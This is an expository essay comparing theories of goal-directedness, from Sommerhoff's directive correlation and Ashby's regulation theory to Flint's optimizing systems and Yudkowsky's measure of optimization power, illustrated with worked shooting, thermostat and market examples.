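Their main example is a British company that had about 65 per cent of the market for a canned vegetable. It spent several million pounds on an automated factory that was economical only for long runs of this product. While it was building the factory, postwar controls on steel strip and tin ended, and small firms that began canning imported fruit needed winter work for their machines. Growers for the new frozen-food trade had surplus crops that were unfit for freezing but could be canned, and supermarkets wanted cheap goods to sell under their own names. Retailers' own varieties had previously had less than 1 per cent of the market, but within three years the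 small canners had more than half.

The factory resembles a gun fixed at one lead, very efficient in the conditions its builders expected and useless in others. Responding to each event separately would not have been enough either, because cheap tins, frozen food and supermarkets threatened the company only in combination. In Sommerhoff's terms, management was mistaken about s. This description is helpful, but it is only an analogy until someone states which products would have matched which market conditions and what would have counted as success.

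The four types of environment do not depend on directive correlation. Fred Emery (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, presented the 1965 paper on them as a development of the open-system thinking of Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Ilya Prigogine. Merrelyn Emery (2026), in *Fifty Years On*, reports that in work published in 1977 he redefined the links within the environment as an "extended social field of directive correlations". She believes this made much greater precision and quantification possible. She also reports that others had cited the 1965 paper more than 7,000 times by 2026, though Fred Emery described it as much cited but little used.

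The four types are imprecise because they supply neither a matching condition nor a set of circumstances over which to test it. Merrelyn Emery assigns a historical period to three of them, with the turbulent environment beginning in about 1953. These dates can't show whether an organization would have responded correctly if its circumstances had been different.

The focal condition is also hard to identify when an organization changes its goal. After many changes of management, the canning company recovered by agreeing on what Emery and Trist call a "redefinition of mission", with a very different range of products. A shooter who misses a bird does not succeed by choosing a new target afterwards, but for a company, giving up an old goal may be the most sensible response to a changed market. To describe this as directive correlation, one would have to name a more lasting goal, such as staying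 in business, and specify which missions would have served it in which markets.

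## Regulation: Ashby's version of the definition

Ashby's theory of regulation starts from a list of what would follow from each response in each set of circumstances. The table of leads and bird speeds is such a list, and the canning company's case lacked one. A *regulator* is the part of a system whose actions keep the outcome within a chosen set despite disturbances, and Ashby wanted to know what a regulator must be like to succeed. His last version of the theory, written with Roger Conant, uses a definition of regulation that they credited to Sommerhoff.

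### Five sets and three mappings

Conant and Ashby illustrate the definition with an airport. The set Z contains everything that might happen there, and G is the subset of good outcomes. R contains the possible events in the control tower. S contains events in the rest of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. D contains disturbances, such as snow or a mechanical emergency. The table matches these sets with Sommerhoff's terms and with the shooting example.

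| Set | Sommerhoff's term | In the shooting example |
|---|---|---|
| D, disturbances | Coenetic variable, c | The bird's speed when first seen |
| R, regulator events | Response variable, a | The lead |
| S, events in the rest of the system | Environmental variable, e | The bird's speed at the moment of firing |
| Z, all outcomes | None | Every possible miss distance, including zero |
| G, good outcomes | Focal condition, G | A miss distance of zero |

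Three *mappings*, or functions from one set to another, connect the sets:

- φ (phi) goes from D to S and gives the event that each disturbance causes in the rest of the system. For a bird that keeps its speed, φ(15) = 15.
- ρ (rho) goes from D to R and gives the regulator's response to each disturbance. For the shooter who adjusts, ρ(15) = 1.5.
- ψ (psi) takes a response from R together with an event from S and gives the outcome in Z. In the shooting example, ψ(a, e) = a − 0.1e, which is how many metres ahead of the bird the shot passes. A negative number means that it passes behind.

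To derive the condition for good regulation, we follow a disturbance d through all three mappings. It leads to the event φ(d) and the response ρ(d), and together these produce the outcome ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)). The regulator is good if this outcome always belongs to G:

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G for every d in D.

In the shooting example, G contains only zero, so this becomes ρ(d) − 0.1φ(d) = 0, which is Sommerhoff's matching condition with new names for the rules r and s.

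Conant and Ashby write the condition more compactly as ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ. Each mapping can be read as a list of pairs. ψ⁻¹(G) lists all pairs of response and event that have a good outcome, which in the shooting example are the three hits. Combining this list with φ gives a second list, which pairs each disturbance with the responses that would deal with it. ⊂ means that every pair in ρ must come from that second list. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016) describes this as a game in which the regulator finds its good moves by applying the part of the table that contains goal values to its opponent's move. A regulator that never responded would satisfy the formula, because an empty list contains no wrong pairs. Conant and Ashby therefore add that ρ must be a mapping, with one response for every disturbance.

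Ashby's version keeps most of Sommerhoff's definition. Since ψ gives an outcome for every pair of response and event, any response can in principle occur with any event, much as orthogonality requires. But the response doesn't have to vary, so the paperweight under the fan is a good regulator, and so is the fixed gun once its pellets spread 0.6 metres to either side.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, deliberately used "regulation" broadly enough to cover both passive and active defences. He compared a tortoise, whose shell makes bites and blows harmless, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. Both prevent disturbances from affecting what matters for survival, such as the volume of blood in the body, but only the fencer's movements are directively correlated with the opponent's.

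Ashby didn't try to explain what makes an outcome the goal either. He assumed throughout the book that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". This is reasonable for an engineer, whose customer usually sets the goal, but it doesn't solve the problem of the hunter with the bent sight.

### How Ashby came to the definition

Ashby had started from a simpler idea in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952), where he defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an organism's "essential variables", such as its temperature and blood glucose, within the limits it needs to survive. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, or may sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs off when it burns fiercer, so its skin stays at a comfortable temperature. Ashby rejected the suggestion that an animal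 behaves adaptively when it responds correctly to a stimulus, because he thought "correctly" could only mean what the experimenter thought the animal ought to do.

Ashby's own definition refers only to the result and makes adaptation a kind of stability. The psychologist William McDougall had contrasted a billiard ball, which stays wherever it comes to rest, with a guinea pig that keeps running back to its hole when someone pushes it away. McDougall thought the guinea pig's behaviour was characteristic of living things, but Ashby saw it as a clear example of stability. A marble in a bowl is also stable. Nagel would have taken this as a reason to add a condition, but Ashby accepted it. He thought one could reasonably see a stable system either as blindly obeying the laws of its nature or as showing "a rudimentary skill" in returning to rest.

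*Design for a Brain* mentions *Analytical Biology* only in a chapter's list of references, next to the 1943 paper on feedback. Ashby cited the 1943 paper again in his 1952 review of Sommerhoff's book, along with two works of his own. By 1956 he thought Sommerhoff's work was more closely connected to his own. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* reproduces Sommerhoff's diagram of directive correlation and matches its terms with Ashby's, which he considered equivalent "if I am not misinterpreting him". He also recommended *Analytical Biology* to readers who wanted to take his own theory further.

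Ashby matched Sommerhoff's environmental circumstances with his own table, T, which he described as "the hard external world", but the two are not quite equivalent. T is a rule that gives an outcome for any disturbance and response, whereas Sommerhoff's e is a circumstance at one moment. The 1970 version separates T into two mappings, φ and ψ, with T(d, r) = ψ(r, φ(d)), and the events in S then correspond to e. Conant and Ashby wrote that Sommerhoff's formulation had by then survived twenty years of scrutiny and covered the great majority of accepted cases of regulation.

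### Correcting errors and responding to causes

A regulator can respond to a disturbance directly, or only once the outcome begins to go wrong. Conant and Ashby call these cause-controlled and error-controlled regulation, and they find both in the cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This error-controlled response is normally only a reserve, because nerves in the skin detect cold air and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood can cool. If someone drives ice-cold air past a cow with a sensitive thermometer in its brain, the temperature there rises without falling first.

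They call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it can never keep the outcome perfectly constant. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a cold draught would cool a tank of water by d degrees if the heater did nothing. For each degree that the water is below its target, the heater supplies enough heat to warm it by nine degrees. If x is the drop in temperature that remains, then

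x = d − 9x, so x = d/10.

A draught that would have cooled the water by ten degrees now cools it by one. A stronger heater could reduce the drop further, but not to zero, because with no drop the heater would add no heat. A heater controlled by a gauge in the draught could supply exactly d degrees of warming and leave no error. Some error-controlled heaters keep increasing their output while the water is too cold, which can eventually remove a steady error. But the water still has to cool before they start, and it cools again whenever the draught gets stronger.

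*An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives a more general reason. An error-controlled regulator gets its information about disturbances from the variable it is meant to keep constant, so the more constant it keeps that variable, the less information it gets.

However, cause control has weaknesses that Conant and Ashby don't discuss. If the gauge reads the draught as a fifth weaker than it is, the water ends up two degrees too cold, which is worse than under error control. And if someone puts a cold flask in the tank, the gauge doesn't react, whereas the error-controlled heater removes nine-tenths of the effect without any information about flasks. So error control is inferior only for disturbances that a regulator can detect and whose effects it can predict. For other disturbances, a reserve like the cow's is valuable.

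The 1943 account explained purpose as negative feedback, which is error control. For Conant and Ashby, feedback is only one of the routes by which information about a disturbance can reach the regulator, R. In a feedback system, the information passes through S, the rest of the system, before it reaches R. Their definition requires only that it reach R by some route. On a strict feedback account, the cow's efforts to keep warm would not count as purposeful until its blood had begun to cool, which seems arbitrary.

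Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require feedback, but it can include feedback if it allows for some error. In the tank, let c be the strength of the draught at t0, measured by the cooling it would cause. By t1 the water has cooled a little and the heater has responded. The environmental variable is the cooling the heater has to make up for, e = c, and the response is the warming it supplies, a = 0.9c. Both depend on the draught, and they differ by 0.1c. If the water can be half a degree too cold without harm, they match closely enough for any draught that would cool it by up to five degrees. A missile that steers all the way to its target has no single moment of response, so its flight has to count as a series of directive correlations, each starting from the current error.

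### How many responses a regulator needs

The table of outcomes also shows how many different responses a regulator must have. Suppose the gun can lead a bird by only 1 or 1.5 metres, while birds still come at 10, 15 and 20 metres per second. With two leads for three speeds, the gun must use the same lead for at least two of the speeds. But each lead gives a different result at each speed. A lead of 1.5 metres, for instance, hits a bird at 15 m/s but passes half a metre behind one at 20 m/s. So whatever rule the gun follows, there must be at least two different miss distances, counting a hit as zero. At best, the gun hits the two slower birds and its shot passes half a metre behind the fastest. With a third lead of 2 metres, every shot can hit.

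The argument works for any numbers. Let N_D be the number of disturbances, N_R the number of responses and N_Z the number of different outcomes that actually occur. If each response gives a particular outcome for at most one disturbance, then that outcome can occur for at most N_R disturbances. N_Z outcomes can therefore cover at most N_R × N_Z disturbances, and since they have to cover them all,

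N_Z ≥ N_D / N_R.

For the gun with two leads, N_Z must be at least 3/2, and so at least 2. Ashby called this bound the *law of requisite variety*, where "variety" means the number of different possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. In his words, "only variety can destroy variety". He stressed that the law follows from the arithmetic of tables and does not depend on experiment, so no new invention could overturn it.

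The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances have different outcomes. This is true of miss distances but may not be true of hits and misses. With pellets that spread 0.6 metres, the gun fixed at 1.5 metres hits all three birds, so one response produces one outcome for three disturbances. Ashby extended the law to such cases. If one response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes becomes N_D / (k × N_R), which for the fixed gun is 3/(3 × 1) = 1. The condition that excluded idle adjustments from directive correlation implies that a system needs at least two responses, and we can use Ashby's law to calculate how many more it needs.

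For example, a photographer with twenty subjects that each need a different exposure and focus must have a camera with at least twenty settings. The law is obvious in this case, but Ashby thought it would be useful for systems too large for intuition. The law sets only a minimum, though. The muddled shooter, who leads slow birds by more than fast ones, has three leads and still gets three different miss distances.

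The hunter with the bent sight also has three leads, and he always misses by half a metre behind the bird, so he is perfect by the standard of variety. Ashby knew that constancy was not enough, since he wrote that a thermostat has to keep the temperature both steady and at the desired level. His law concerns only steadiness. This limitation is less serious because a constant error is easy to correct. The hunter's rule for adjusting to different speeds is already right, so he only needs the sight straightened.

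### Whether a good regulator must be a model

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. To prove this, they replace the requirement that outcomes belong to G with a measure of how much the outcomes vary. This measure is the *entropy* of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome z and Σ means that we add up the terms for all of them. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and about 1.6 bits when there are three equally likely outcomes. A regulator is *optimal* if no other would give a lower entropy. The hunter with the bent sight is therefore optimal. If all three speeds are equally common, the muddled shooter does exactly as well as the gun fixed at 1.5 metres, although his misses are twice as large.

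According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's events. That is, a mapping h from S to R assigns one response to each event in the system.

The proof begins with regulators that may choose at random between responses to the same event. For example, a shooter might always hit birds flying at 10 and 20 m/s, but toss a coin to decide whether to lead birds flying at 15 m/s by 1.5 metres or 1 metre. Five shots in six hit, one in six passes half a metre behind the bird, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If he chooses 1.5 metres more often, hits become more common and the entropy falls, reaching zero when he always chooses 1.5 metres.

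The same step works for any regulator. If its responses to one event lead to two different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common overall, or either one if they are equally common. An optimal regulator can't be improved this way, so it can vary its response to an event only when the outcome is the same anyway. For example, a shooter with a double-barrelled gun might toss a coin to decide which barrel to fire. Choosing a single response for each event therefore doesn't change the entropy, and the result is the function h.

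Conant and Ashby concluded from this that engineers would no longer need to worry that building a model was a waste of time, and that a brain must form models of its surroundings to be a successful and efficient regulator. But as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the theorem doesn't prove what the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims. It applies only to the simplest optimal regulators. The shooter who tosses a coin between barrels isn't one of these, but is just as successful. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues credit John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing this in earlier blog posts. Conant and Ashby had conceded the point themselves, but considered all the exceptions "unnecessarily complex".

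The word "model" is a bigger problem, because h guarantees only that the response depends on nothing except the event. The adjusting shooter's lead is always a tenth of the bird's speed, so it is a kind of scaled copy of that speed, but the theorem doesn't require the gun to contain anything that could predict where a bird will go. If one response suits every event, then h is constant, and a paperweight counts as a model of the draught. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that one could seemingly prove almost any claim of this sort by adjusting the definitions, but they thought their own case was still worth stating.

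The theorem adds little to directive correlation, because if each circumstance requires its own response, a is already a function of e under the matching condition f(a, e) = 0. The proof also assumes that the regulator can change its response to one event without changing its response to others. A shooter in fog who can't tell a bird flying at 15 m/s from one flying at 20 m/s can't do this.

### Attributing beliefs to a regulator

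Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in machines and simulations, have built many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. These agents look like counterexamples to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Virgo and colleagues respond by redefining what it means to have a model. Their test is whether an observer could consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings.

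In Virgo and colleagues' model, the agent takes an action that depends on its current state, receives a reading from its sensors, and moves to a new state. The environment also has states, which change according to what the agent does. The goal, G, is a set of combinations of agent and environment states, so it can concern the temperature of a room or the agent's own temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G contains at least one subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. They call such a subset a *regulating set*.

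For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. After each change, a thermostat switches the heating on if the room is at 20 degrees or below, and off if it is at 21 or above. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 22 degrees. One regulating set has four members: heating on with the room at 19 or 20, and heating off with the room at 21 or 22. Each member leads to another member of the set.

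An observer can now say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heating is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room had been at 19 or 20 degrees with the heating on would expect it to be at 20 or 21 next. If the thermostat then read 21 or above, they would conclude that the room was at 21, which is consistent with the thermostat's belief when the heating is off. The thermostat's new belief is less precise than this conclusion, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details.

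They prove that the same method works for every good regulator. If we take an agent's belief in each of its states to be the list of environment states that accompany that state in the regulating set, its beliefs will always update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. Conversely, an agent with such beliefs about its actual environment is a good regulator. The proof is for deterministic systems that change in steps.

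It can do this because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes, and saying that it believes the door is where it should be explains nothing. The theorem also applies to a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues therefore don't conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that the way to design a regulator is to build a model first.

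Their approach also gives up Sommerhoff's aim of a definition that doesn't depend on an observer. Apart from a technical choice about the order of events, their definition of regulation treats agent and environment alike, just as Sommerhoff's formula treats shooter and bird alike. They explain that the observer decides which of the two is the agent, what its goal is and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. The patterns that allow this interpretation are real, but different observers can attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system. They suggest that one might remove the observer by studying every possible division into agent and environment and every possible goal, or by arguing that survival is more fundamental than other goals.

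Conant and Ashby's definition is also more permissive than Sommerhoff's, because a regulating set can consist of a single course of events. The gun on a timer hit three birds only because they happened to arrive in the right order. If the birds kept coming in that order and the timer kept repeating its settings, the gun would keep hitting them and would be a good regulator. It would even have a model of the birds, since each position of the timer would correspond to a belief about the next bird's speed. But the condition has to hold for every disturbance in D, so the gun fails it if D includes other orders of arrival.

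## Comparison with basins of attraction and robustness

On this definition, a good regulator only has to stay within its goal once it is there. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, is more concerned with how a system gets there. He calls something an *optimizing system* if it tends to move into a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if perturbed on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of all the system's parts, much like a state, and a *perturbation* is a change imposed from outside during the process.

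Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the guess x = 1 and makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible by repeatedly replacing x with x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). The first step takes x from 1 to 1.004. If someone overwrites x with another number halfway through, the program carries on from there and ends with the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

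He describes the basin as every number that x can hold, but it is smaller than that. The expression (x² − 2)² is also zero at −√2, and a starting guess of −1 leads there. From a guess of 30, x goes to about −78, then to about 1,800, and keeps growing in magnitude. Positive guesses below about 15.9 all lead to the right answer. So even for a program of a few lines, we have to calculate the basin rather than assume it from the goal.

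### Balls, bottle caps and trees

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone knocks it on the way. Nagel wanted to exclude such cases, but Flint accepts them, as Ashby did, and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The ball and robot together can cope with more kinds of perturbation, so they optimize more strongly.

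The definition still excludes many systems. Moving one billiard ball while the others are in motion changes where they come to rest, so the balls have no target that they reach despite such disturbances. A satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in its new one. Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that nearby paths converge on, but his earlier verdict is right because nothing draws the satellite back. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only if the water is already there, so the basin is no larger than the target. The universe drifts towards disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered, so it is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

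Flint suggests three ways to compare the systems that qualify. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dual. A tree isn't, because although it grows to full size from a seed, and grows back if someone cuts it off at the base, no separate part of it makes the rest grow. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory would make it move the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change would make the ball roll to a different place.

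### The two definitions term by term

The focal condition corresponds to the target set, and the range of the coenetic variable corresponds to part of the basin. The other terms match less well.

| Sommerhoff | Flint |
|---|---|
| Coenetic variable, c | One feature of the starting configuration |
| Range, C | A slice of the basin of attraction |
| Response a and environmental variable e | Two parts of the system, if it is dual |
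| Matching condition, f(a, e) = 0 | None |
| Focal condition, G, at t2 | Target set, with no fixed time of arrival |
| None | Perturbations during the process |

Suppose matching is sufficient for G in the stated background circumstances. Since response and circumstance match for every value of c in C, every start in the range leads to the target. The range is only a slice of the basin, because only c varies within it. If the shooter would also hit the bird from a metre further left, or with a different gun, the full basin includes those starts too.

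Directive correlation shows that a system reaches its target, but not that it stays there. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) draws the same distinction in a formal version of Flint's ideas, set in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step by fixed rules. A pattern of cells *achieves* a property if it has the property at some step, and *fixes* it if it has the property at every step from some point on. Directive correlation requires only that G occur at t2, so the sailor's boat may be level at t2 and tip with the next gust.

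The converse fails, since a system can reach its target from everywhere in a large basin without any directive correlation. The basin may not divide into a response and a circumstance that can vary independently. The marble in its bowl has no such division, and it is hard to see what division of a whole tree would account for its reaching full size. A botanist could find directive correlations inside the tree, such as between the angle of a leaf and the direction of the light, but each would have its own focal condition, and the definition includes no rule for combining them. In other cases, the response may not vary. The gun fixed at a lead of 1.5 metres hits all three birds once its pellets spread far enough, so all three speeds lie in the basin although its lead never changes.

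Some directive correlations also fail Flint's test. A stick laid across two candles that burn at the same rate stays level, even if a draught makes both burn faster. But if someone cuts a centimetre off one candle, the stick tilts and never recovers. The two steel posts do recover when someone heats one with a blowlamp and then stops. Adding robustness to Sommerhoff's definition would therefore exclude the candles but not the posts.

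It wouldn't settle what the goal is either. By Flint's definition, bending the hunter's sight retargets him rather than making him fail, because this small change gives the system a new target half a metre behind the bird. *Defining optimization*, an undated page by a research group, lists a more general version of this problem among its difficult cases. Whatever path a system takes, someone could say that it was optimizing for exactly that outcome. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* proposes looking for the smallest property that a pattern achieves in every situation under consideration. That would favour narrow descriptions of the goal, but "hit the point half a metre behind the bird" is as narrow as "hit the bird".

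The comparison helps Sommerhoff with one problem. His formula treats shooter and bird alike, which raised the possibility that the bird was trying to be hit. Flint faces a similar puzzle, which he takes from Daniel Filan. A man can't earn money without a liver, so his liver might seem to be an optimizer working to make money. Flint replies that we might as well ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The man and the economy around him form an optimizing system, and there need not be an answer to which part does the optimizing. Sommerhoff could say the same of the shooter and the bird. But then his definition would no longer tell us which of them has the goal, which is usually what people want to know.

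### After the shot has left the gun

Suppose the bird is flying at 15 metres per second and the shot takes a tenth of a second to reach it, so the shooter aims 1.5 metres ahead. Just after the shooter fires, the bird takes fright and speeds up to 20 metres per second. It flies 2 metres before the shot arrives, and the shot passes half a metre behind it. The shooter misses even though the directive correlation was perfect. The definition does not cover changes that happen after the response.

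A homing missile could correct for this by updating its aim every tenth of a second to the point the bird will reach if it keeps its present speed. If the missile takes one second to reach the bird's line of flight, it aims 15 metres ahead of the bird at launch. The bird immediately speeds up to 20 metres per second, so it has flown 2 metres by the first correction and will fly another 18 in the remaining 0.9 seconds. The missile shifts its aim to 20 metres from the bird's starting point and hits.

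Each correction is itself a directive correlation. The coenetic variable is the bird's position and speed as the missile detects them, the response is the missile's new course, and the focal condition is that this course will meet the bird's. A disturbance that disrupts one correlation becomes part of the starting condition for the next. A chain of directive correlations can therefore provide much of the robustness that a single one lacks, subject to three limits.

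The most obvious limit is that nothing corrects for changes after the last link. If the bird speeds up just after the final correction at 0.9 seconds, when it has flown 13.5 metres, it flies another 2 metres before the missile arrives. The missile arrives at 15 metres and passes half a metre behind the bird, as the shot did. Such a miss equals the change in speed multiplied by the time between the last correction and the missile's arrival. To keep the miss within 0.3 metres when a bird might change speed by 5 m/s, the missile must make its last correction no more than 0.06 seconds before it arrives.

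Each disturbance must also leave the system within the range of the next link. A missile that can shift its aim by only 0.4 metres at each correction can make up 3.6 metres in nine corrections. It needs to make up 5 metres, so it passes 1.4 metres behind the bird. The disturbance must leave the missile's rule intact as well. Flint points out that highly dual systems tend to be fragile in this way. A self-driving car may still find its route after someone moves it across the road, but not after someone alters the wrong part of its computer's memory.

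*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* suggests a way to do without the separate idea of perturbation. It defines a pattern as robust for a target within a set of surroundings if the pattern achieves the target in all of them, which is very close to Sommerhoff's requirement that the match hold for every c in C. This definition also covers later collisions, because the surroundings can include from the start a moving pattern that will hit the first one after some number of steps.

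We can treat the frightened bird in the same way. Suppose a hawk that was already behind the trees at t0 startled it. If we include the hawk in the coenetic variable, the shooter succeeds only on days without hawks. The missile succeeds with or without a hawk, because the hawk affects the bird's flight, which the missile follows. Robustness to perturbation is then the range of coenetic-variable values over which the system succeeds, provided that t1 is late enough for the response to reflect what has happened. This doesn't cover changes with no cause in the initial situation we described, such as an experimenter reaching in.

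A long review posted under Flint's essay argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a perturbed system will still reach the target if and only if it remains inside the basin. This is correct as long as the states in the basin describe the whole system. Before the shooter reacts, birds at all three speeds are in the basin. Once a shot with a 1.5-metre lead is in the air, only a bird at 15 m/s is still in it. The marble's basin doesn't shrink like this, so the marble can be knocked at any time and still reach its target.

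### Objections to defining goals by attractors

The same reviewer observes that a target set with a basin is what mathematicians call an *attractor*, so the definition isn't new. Flint himself says the two ideas are very close. The reviewer's main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, and that without this condition bacteria and runaway global warming would pose the same kind of danger as AI. Sommerhoff's medium-term correlations partly meet this objection, because the shooter who adjusts to new cartridges didn't know at the start of the season how fast they would be.

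Reaching the target eventually is also a weak requirement. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) notes that something moving at random along a line or over a plane will eventually reach any given point, if there are no boundaries or repelling forces. A drunkard who wanders at random and stops on reaching home would therefore have an enormous basin, and he would still get home if someone turned him round. To exclude him, a definition has to say how soon he must arrive, as Sommerhoff's does with t2. Flint considers a time limit for another reason, which is that every system eventually runs out of energy and decays.

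The comments under *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* raise a different problem. In one example, two distant planets are about to collide under their own gravity, and the universe as a whole will reach that outcome whatever people on Earth do. If we regard humanity as the agent and the rest of the universe as its surroundings, humanity is robust for the collision. Sommerhoff's definition excludes this case because the collision doesn't require human actions to match the surroundings.

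*Defining optimization* accepts that simple attractors are optimizers, though boring ones, and reserves the word "agents" for a more interesting class. It also reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted yet. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal more narrowly, as a *far-from-equilibrium* attractor. He argues that this explains why goal-directed systems reach the same end from different starting points and compensate for disturbances.

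A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay as it is. A marble at rest and two posts at air temperature need no such flow, so this condition excludes them. A windmill's fantail probably qualifies because the wind keeps flowing through the mill, whereas requiring a separate source of energy would have excluded it. But a whirlpool in a draining bath also qualifies, and Bedau's objection that nothing is good or bad for a whirlpool still applies.

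*A Matter of Time* (2026) adds a norm that might answer him. It describes goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organisation to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to continue. The goal then comes from the organisation and not from a designer. This suits organisms better than missiles, which don't maintain themselves, but Sommerhoff wanted a definition that covered both. *A Matter of Time* also warns that a system can return to such an attractor without anticipating anything. Directive correlation often involves a kind of anticipation, as when the sailor leans out before the boat has tipped.

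An experiment with artificial creatures shows how an attractor and a directive correlation can occur together. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1. Some Lenia patterns keep their shape as they travel across the grid. They hid parts of the grid, so that no information from those parts could reach a pattern, and released four such creatures in ten environments, facing in each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions or skirt their edges, while the other died when it met them.

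Nobody had designed the creatures to avoid anything. Cool and colleagues explain the turning by treating each creature's shape as an attractor that leaves its position and heading free. A hidden region distorts the shape, and the creature may be facing another way once the shape recovers. Hiding a small patch on the right of a creature's body generally made it turn left, and vice versa. Large turns followed only long recoveries with heavy distortion, so the creatures that turned most sharply had come close to breaking up.

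In Sommerhoff's terms, the coenetic variable is the side on which the hidden region first affects the creature. The response is the direction of the creature's turn, the environmental variable is where the region lies, and the focal condition is survival. The attractor explains why the creature regains its shape, while the directive correlation describes how its turn suits the obstacle. Sommerhoff's terms fit some creatures better than others. One can spend long periods under heavy occlusion without dying, so it doesn't always need to turn away to survive.

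### Improbability in bits

Sommerhoff thought that the results of directive processes were highly improbable in advance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to measure this. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by how much an agent would prefer them, and asks what fraction are at least as good as the one that occurred. The smaller the fraction, the more optimization there has been:

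bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes, for which this is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. In the shooting example, three of the nine pairs of lead and speed are hits. If all nine are equally likely, a hit is worth log₂(9/3), or about 1.58 bits. Hitting all three birds, which has one chance in twenty-seven, is worth three times as much, about 4.75 bits.

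The measure can also give credit for near misses, which the matching condition can't do without a margin for error. Of the nine pairs, four miss by half a metre and two by a whole metre. If closer is better, seven of the nine are at least as good as a half-metre miss, so a half-metre miss scores log₂(9/7), about 0.36 bits, and a whole-metre miss scores zero.

These figures depend on how the outcomes are ranked and how likely each would be without any optimization. For someone who only wants the shot to pass half a metre behind the bird, two of the nine pairs succeed, so success is worth about 2.17 bits, more than a hit is worth to the shooter. Now suppose that nine birds in ten fly at 15 m/s and that guns nearly always come set to a lead of 1.5 metres, with the other speeds and leads sharing the remainder equally. A hit would then happen by chance about 81 or 82 times in a hundred, and would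 be worth only 0.3 bits.

With continuous quantities, the number of bits can be infinite. A comment on *draft introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of a process that could produce any number from 0 to 1 and produces exactly the most preferred one. Sommerhoff's exact matching condition has the same consequence, since a random lead has no chance of being exactly right. Allowing a margin for error makes the number finite. If leads range evenly from 0 to 3 metres and the shot can be off by 0.3 metres either way, a fifth of them hit a bird flying at 15 m/s, so a hit counts as 2.3 bits. Reducing the margin to 0.03 metres raises this to 5.6 bits.

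But even an infinite number of bits would not show that something had a goal, as Stern's example of refraction shows, and a lucky hit scores as many bits as a skilled one. Flint therefore looks at whether a system would still reach its target after a perturbation, rather than at how improbable the result was. Like Sommerhoff, he needs to know what would have happened in other cases.

Yudkowsky treats improbability partly as evidence, because a result that would be very surprising without an optimizer suggests that there is one. A comment under his essay objects that we also have to ask how likely the result would be with one. If we knew that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would count against there being one. For the shooter, the two calculations agree because a perfect shooter always hits. A random shooter hits a third of the time, so each hit triples the odds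 of skill over luck.

He also says that describing something as having a goal is worthwhile only if it helps us predict the outcome better than a simpler description would. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say that, and there is no reason to add that it wants to. This standard depends on the observer, and he accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to describe people as having goals. Sommerhoff wanted a relation that would hold whether or not anyone found it useful.

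Another measure is how much variation a process removes. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that pursuing a goal means turning many initial states into few final ones, and so reducing entropy. With three equally common speeds, a shooter who always hits removes 1.58 bits of entropy. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same number for a single hit, but the two measures differ, because on Samengo's the hunter with the bent sight also removes 1.58 bits.

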